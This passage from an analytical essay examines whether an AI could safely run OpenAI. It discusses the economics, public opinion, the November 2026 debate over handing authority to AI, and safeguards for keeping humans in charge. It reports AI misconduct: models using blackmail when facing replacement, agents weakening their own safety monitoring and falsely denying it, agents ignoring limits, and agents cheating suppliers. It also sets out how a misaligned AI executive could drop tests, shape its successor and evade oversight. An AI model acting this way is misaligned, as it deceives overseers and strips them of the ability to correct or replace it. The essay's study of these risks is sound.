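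The most common complaint is that Altman can afford to be replaced. Thubron put Altman's fortune at around $2 billion and listed three homes worth about $86 million in total. At a 3% annual return, that fortune would bring in $60 million a year without any salary. A call-centre worker replaced by AI loses the income that pays the rent, and may have to look for work just as other companies are making the same cuts. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

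Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, attributes the difference to power. He cites an analysis of employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor that found people in leadership roles described AI most positively. Leaders usually decide how their company uses AI, and other employees have to live with the decision. Altman would presumably also have a say in when and how an AI replaced him, which few workers can expect.

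This complaint is a strong objection to treating Altman's attitude as an example for others. When he told Forbes that he should be the most willing to step aside, he was offering to give up something he could easily live without. The complaint doesn't bear on whether an AI could run OpenAI or whether Altman is sincere. He would still give up influence, which he seems to value more than money.

### Would competition force people to accept it?

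Even if most people go on disliking the idea, economists could argue that AI chief executives would eventually spread anyway if AI-run companies did better. Such a company could charge less or invest more, and would win customers from its rivals. Shareholders in those rivals would see the difference and press their boards to follow. Boards that refused would lose business until they gave in or another company bought theirs.

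A hypothetical company shows how strong this pressure could be. With sales of $1 billion and costs of $900 million, it makes a profit of $100 million. If an AI chief executive cut costs by 2%, profit would rise by $18 million, or 18%, a gain few boards would ignore.

But customers, lenders and staff can refuse to deal with the company or demand better terms. If 2% of customers left, and the company had made 40 cents of profit on each dollar they spent, it would lose $8 million. If its lenders then wanted two extra percentage points of interest on $500 million of debt, that would cost another $10 million, and together these losses would cancel the whole gain. Lenders might reasonably ask for more because it is unclear who would answer for an AI's mistakes. With a 10% cut in costs, the gain would be $90 million, and a boycott would have to be far larger to cancel it.

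People can avoid a company run by an AI only if they know that an AI runs it and have an alternative. Someone choosing a chatbot can easily switch and has probably heard of Altman, but few drivers know who runs the company that made their brake pads. The first successful AI chief executives may therefore run companies the public has never heard of, which would make it harder for OpenAI to be first.

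Staff have more power when their skills are scarce. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees helped to bring Altman back by threatening to leave. Warehouse workers could not make such a threat as easily, and the Minecraft experiment suggests that some workers might not notice they had a reason to make one.

Competition can also be slow to remove badly run companies. Bandiera and colleagues estimated that some of the manufacturers they studied had the wrong type of chief executive, yet those companies were still in business. The argument also depends on AI-run companies doing better, and none has yet been shown to do so in a real market.

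If they do, competition is most likely to favour a human chief executive who follows an AI's decisions. The company would get most of the AI's advantage, and customers and lenders would still have a person to deal with. Many people might accept this, as they would with AI reading medical scans, if the company were open about it and the person could really overrule the AI. If the company pretended that the person made the decisions, it could lose their trust as soon as an employee told a reporter.

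## Would it be safe for an AI to run a company that builds AI?

Letting an AI run a company that builds AI would not be safe with the systems of December 2026, unless people kept control of how the company trains, tests and releases its models. An AI that ran any company badly could ruin it, but one that ran OpenAI badly could also pass its faults on to the next AI and weaken the checks that would have revealed them.

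### What is different about an AI company

OpenAI's chief executive influences what the next model learns from, which tests it must pass, when the company releases it and how much computing power the safety researchers get. An AI in that post would therefore help shape its own likely successor, which it would not do if it ran a car company. It would also have a say in how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, including itself.

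AI already does part of the work of building AI. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and Anthropic described how successive models speed each other up as a "closed loop" in the filing for its share listing. People still set the research priorities and decide what to release, but an AI chief executive would take over many of those decisions.

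The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could still halt a release, but it would rely on reports from the company, and the AI would influence what went into them.

### How a fault could carry forward

Suppose training has given a model a slight tendency to care more about passing safety tests than about being safe. This is plausible, because training rewards good scores. The fault could then spread in five steps:

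1. **The company misses the fault.** A model that is good at passing tests looks safe. Outside evaluators might catch the problem with tests the model has never seen.
2. **The board appoints the model.** A trial period with a small budget would limit the damage, although a model that recognises a trial may behave better until it ends.
3. **The AI drops a slow, expensive test to release the next model sooner.** This looks like good management, but it happens to be the test most likely to expose the fault. The board could prevent this by controlling the list of tests itself.
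4. **The AI produces and grades much of the next model's training material.** The next model picks up the same tendency. People could check a sample by hand and have another company's model grade the rest.
5. **The new model passes the remaining tests and takes over.** It has more ability and the same fault. Before the change, people could run every test the company has ever used, including the ones it dropped.

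This can happen without the AI plotting anything. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a model that preferred owls to generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not appear when the two models had different starting points, which is a good reason to involve another developer's model in the fourth step.

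Control of the tests matters most. If each of five independent tests catches a fault 80% of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if the company runs essentially the same test on five generations of models, a fault that slips through the first time will probably slip through every time, and the chance of missing it stays close to one in five. An AI chief executive that trimmed the tests to save money could move the company towards the second situation without anyone noticing.

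The chain could also break by itself. A new model might lose the fault through better training or by luck. An AI that wanted its successors to share its goals would face the same difficulty as human developers, who cannot reliably give a model the goals they intend.

### An AI with the wrong goals

Safety researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. The argument that a misaligned chief executive could escape human control has four premises:

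- Developers cannot yet reliably set a model's goals.
- A model with the wrong goals would usually achieve more of them by staying in charge, since any replacement would pursue something else.
- The job would give it the means to stay, including money, computing power and people who carry out its orders.
- The directors might not notice until it was too late to remove it.

Few people dispute that developers cannot reliably set a model's goals. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that alignment methods do not always work and thought these problems would probably continue after more powerful AI arrived.

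It is less certain that a misaligned model would try to stay in charge. A model may have no lasting goals beyond its current task, and developers can train it to accept being switched off. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid its AI systems to resist shutdown, pursue unauthorised objectives, avoid oversight or change their behaviour when they detect a test. Such a code cannot make a model obey, but it gives testers specific behaviours to check for.

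The same article quotes objections from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, who points out that self-driving cars and robots still fail at tasks people find routine. This offers little reassurance about an AI chief executive, because chief executives work mostly through conversations and documents, which AI handles much better than physical tasks.

People could also choose the wrong goals for the AI. At the end of the October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Altman imagined a superintelligence that had passed its safety tests and was waiting for someone to type in its first instruction. He had sent the question of what that instruction should be to the Dalai Lama through an acquaintance, but he had no answer of his own. OpenAI's board would face a smaller version of this problem. If it told the AI to raise the company's value, the AI might behave like the vending-machine agents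 that cheated their suppliers. An instruction to make AGI benefit all of humanity would leave the AI to decide what counts as a benefit.

Altman demands a safety case before OpenAI trains or releases a model, as he also told Fortune in September 2026. This requirement applies even to a model that only answers customers' questions. A model that ran the company would need a much stronger case, because it could do more damage before anyone stopped it.

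### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work and thinking, so they have to keep people reasonably content. About 60% of America's national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of that work, people would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their power as customers.

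Competition would push companies to replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms stop investing in workers' skills once they expect AI to replace those workers. A firm that planned to appoint an AI chief executive might stop preparing people for senior jobs, and after some years nobody at the company would be able to take over if the board dismissed the AI.

In November 2023, 700 OpenAI employees forced the board to take Altman back by threatening to resign. The threat worked because the company could not run without them, and it would have little effect if AI agents did nearly all of the work. Whether or not the employees were right in 2023, a future staff would want the same power if it believed its AI chief executive was dangerous.

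Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the forces that speed up the loss of influence but leave out those that slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The state bills against AI officers and the polls on AI bosses support his argument, since opposition has formed before any large company has appointed an AI boss.

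However, people can resist an AI running a company only if they know about it. If a human signs the AI's decisions, as the law now encourages, a company could hand control to an AI without the public learning of it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a Harvard lecture, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), that much of the AI industry believes AI will inevitably end up running companies and governments, although not everyone who believes this thinks it would be good. Ball rejects that belief. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now. But he conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.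 If OpenAI did well under an AI head, it would be the first large example of such a company.

### Altman's fear of an accident

Altman has described a similar danger. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, he listed three frightening possibilities: a criminal misuses AI, an AI takes over on purpose, or people come to rely on systems they do not understand. In the third case, he said, "society can just veer off in a sort of strange direction", even though nobody intended harm. The Washington Times (2025) noted that he offered reassurance about only the first two.

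In October, Altman gave Cowen a more specific version of this fear, that AI models might "accidentally take over the world" through persuasion. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might gradually convince people of something without anyone intending it. Altman found this scarier than a deliberate takeover and thought people discussed it too little. Cowen replied that as a professor he found people hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

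So far, the evidence on persuasion is closer to Cowen's view. In the donation experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, people found an AI adviser more convincing than a human but gave no more money. But a single conversation is a poor test of influence that builds up over years, and a tiny effect on each person can add up across many users. Altman told Cowen that about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people, used ChatGPT each week. If the model changed the mind of one user in a hundred, it would change eight million minds.

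At present, OpenAI's managers can notice that ChatGPT is nudging its users towards some opinion and correct it. If a version of the same model ran the company, it might share the opinion and see nothing to correct. It would also talk every day to the employees and directors who were supposed to be watching it, and might nudge them towards the same opinion.

### An AI that obeys too well

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the risk from an AI that does exactly what someone tells it to. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers, officials or employees, who can refuse. AI could replace them. The paper describes how a small group might exploit this by making AI systems openly loyal to one leader, giving them secret loyalties, or keeping the most capable systems for itself.

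All three could happen at a company that builds AI. Altman, or an engineer with access to the training process, might secretly control an AI that everyone else believed was independent. The board would think it had appointed a neutral chief executive, while one person ran the company without being accountable for it. If other firms used the same model as their chief executive, that person could influence them too. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a related outcome, in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, unlikely but worth examining.

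The same concern applies to human chief executives of AI companies, so it is not simply a reason to keep Altman. An AI that had published instructions and refused illegal orders from anyone might be harder to misuse than an ambitious person with loyal deputies. The danger depends on who can change the AI's instructions and whether others would find out.

To keep the AI under control if its goals are misaligned, a board may want it to obey a particular person without question, but that gives the person great power. Requiring several people to approve any change to the AI's instructions would help with both problems, though it would slow corrections in an emergency.

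### What agents have done with real authority

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested leading models from several developers as agents inside fictional companies. When a company planned to replace the model or had goals that conflicted with the model's, models from every developer sometimes acted against the company. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of trials. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options and knew of no such case in real use, so the figure does not predict how often this would happen. But the result is relevant to an AI chief executive because the model acted when it faced being replaced, and a board must be able to replace its chief executive.

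Altman told Fortune that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents according to The Harvard Crimson, was the company's biggest single wake-up call. From what OpenAI has said, the agents seem to have ignored limits in order to complete their task, rather than to gain power. A chief executive with that fault could still do enormous harm, since a large company faces legal and ethical limits every day.

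In October, OpenAI reported two cases that bear more directly on its own leadership, which ABC News described in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be a harmless result of the agents being too persistent, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

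Those agents had misread their instructions. An AI chief executive could weaken monitoring without misreading anything, because deciding how the company monitors its systems is part of the job. It could cut the monitoring budget openly and give a good business reason. The false denial is just as troubling, since a board learns most of what it knows about a company from the chief executive.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is, because companies publish the striking cases but rarely the number of uneventful ones. Anthropic's figures for August are an exception. They imply that its automatic monitor blocked over 21,000 of its agents' decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Many of these were probably trivial or false alarms. That rate would be excellent for a human manager, but the agents made about a billion decisions that month, far more than any human manager could.

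### The case in favour

An AI has some advantages over a person as the head of a dangerous business. A company can record everything its AI reads, writes and orders, but it can't replay Altman's informal conversations. Before appointing an AI, a board could test it in thousands of invented crises, which no human candidate would accept. The board could also run two versions side by side on the same decision and require a human signature for anything that is hard to reverse.

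Human chief executives also fail, and some do wrong deliberately, as the frauds at Enron and WorldCom showed. OpenAI's board once accused Altman of a lack of candour. A person may also rush a release to protect a share price or a reputation. An AI has no personal money at stake, and a company could train it to report bad news at once.

These advantages are real but smaller than they seem. A full record is useful only if someone reads it, and at Anthropic people look at only a tiny share of the transcripts that its monitor flags. Other AI systems can read the rest, but they may share blind spots with the AI they monitor, as Seymour Cash did with Claudius in the office shop. A board learns little from test crises if the AI knows they are tests, and Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that a simulated vending machine was a test. The veto works when the AI describes the decision honestly.

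A bad human chief executive also has limits that an AI would lack. Altman can mislead only a limited number of people in a day, and his deputies can go to the board without his knowledge, as some did in 2023. If the deputies were copies of the AI chief executive, the board would hear the same account from all of them.

The case for an AI chief executive is much stronger at a company that does not build AI. If an AI ran a hotel chain dishonestly, the chain's rivals, its creditors and the courts would eventually correct it, and the next chief executive would not inherit its faults.

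### The dispute of November 2026

In November, leaders of three AI companies argued in public about how much people should leave to AI. On 18 November, Altman called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Four days later, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in an essay on the coming of superintelligence, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports Wang's warning that research could advance faster than people can understand or monitor it. Altman mainly worried that people would choose to give up control, while Wang thought they might become unable to keep it once AI systems built their own successors.

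Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, that both men were directing their remarks at Anthropic. Her sources said some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI once it performs better, although he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In November 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to humans. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

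Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He favoured the second in many cases and said it could save many lives. On government, he wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, describes his comparison with autocracy: a dictator might decide faster than a parliament, but that would not justify having a dictator.

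Amodei also attacked his rivals. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The complaint is partly fair to Altman, who sells agents that do more and more work unsupervised and has never withdrawn his succession plan, but it overlooks the weeks of training that OpenAI gave up in 2026. Amodei had his own reasons to calm the public, since Anthropic had listed its shares the week before and their price had just fallen below where it started.

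In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to conclude from Amodei's essays that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of people in AI safety support a handover. The estimate is her own impression, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). In it, she quotes an employee of a large AI company who sounded resigned. He called rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but could see no other once superintelligence existed.

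In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) also opposes a handover, but considers such declarations inadequate. He argues that strong forces will push towards a handover, and that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." His criticism applies to all three executives, because none of them has said in detail which decisions people must keep.

### Is running a company a task?

Amodei did not say which side of his line a chief executive's job falls on. The tasks he gave as examples end, as when a car reaches its destination or a drug passes its trial, and somebody else decides whether the result is good. A chief executive's work has no such end, and much of it consists of deciding what a good result would be. A chief executive also has power over people, including over whether they keep their jobs. In these respects, the job resembles governing.

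But a company differs from a state because customers can go elsewhere, employees can resign, and courts can overrule it. The public doesn't elect human chief executives either, so it would lose no vote if an AI took over. According to EconoTimes, the AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out during the dispute that ordinary people already have little say in which potentially dangerous AI products companies release. Running a hotel chain with many competitors is therefore closer to performing a task than to governing, but running a company becomes more like governing as the company becomes harder to avoid.

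A company that builds AI is a clearer case, because Amodei made an exception for it. He said it may make sense to stop or slow the use of AI to develop the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision, since its abilities could then grow faster than people can control. An AI chief executive of OpenAI would direct that work. So even by the standard of Amodei, whose rivals accuse him of wanting a handover, the appointment would be acceptable only if people supervised the research closely.

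A company could meet this condition by dividing the job. People would decide what the models learn, which tests they must pass, how the company monitors them and when it releases them. The AI would run the rest, such as sales, finance, offices and customer support. AI would then run most of a large company, though not "the whole thing" that Altman promised Cowen.

It would be hard to keep the AI's business decisions separate from people's safety decisions. Suppose the AI signed contracts that the company could fulfil only by releasing a new model in March. The people responsible for safety could still formally refuse in February, but they would have to choose between releasing the model before testing was finished and breaching contracts worth billions. To keep them free to refuse, the board would also have to approve any promise that depends on a model the company has not yet tested.
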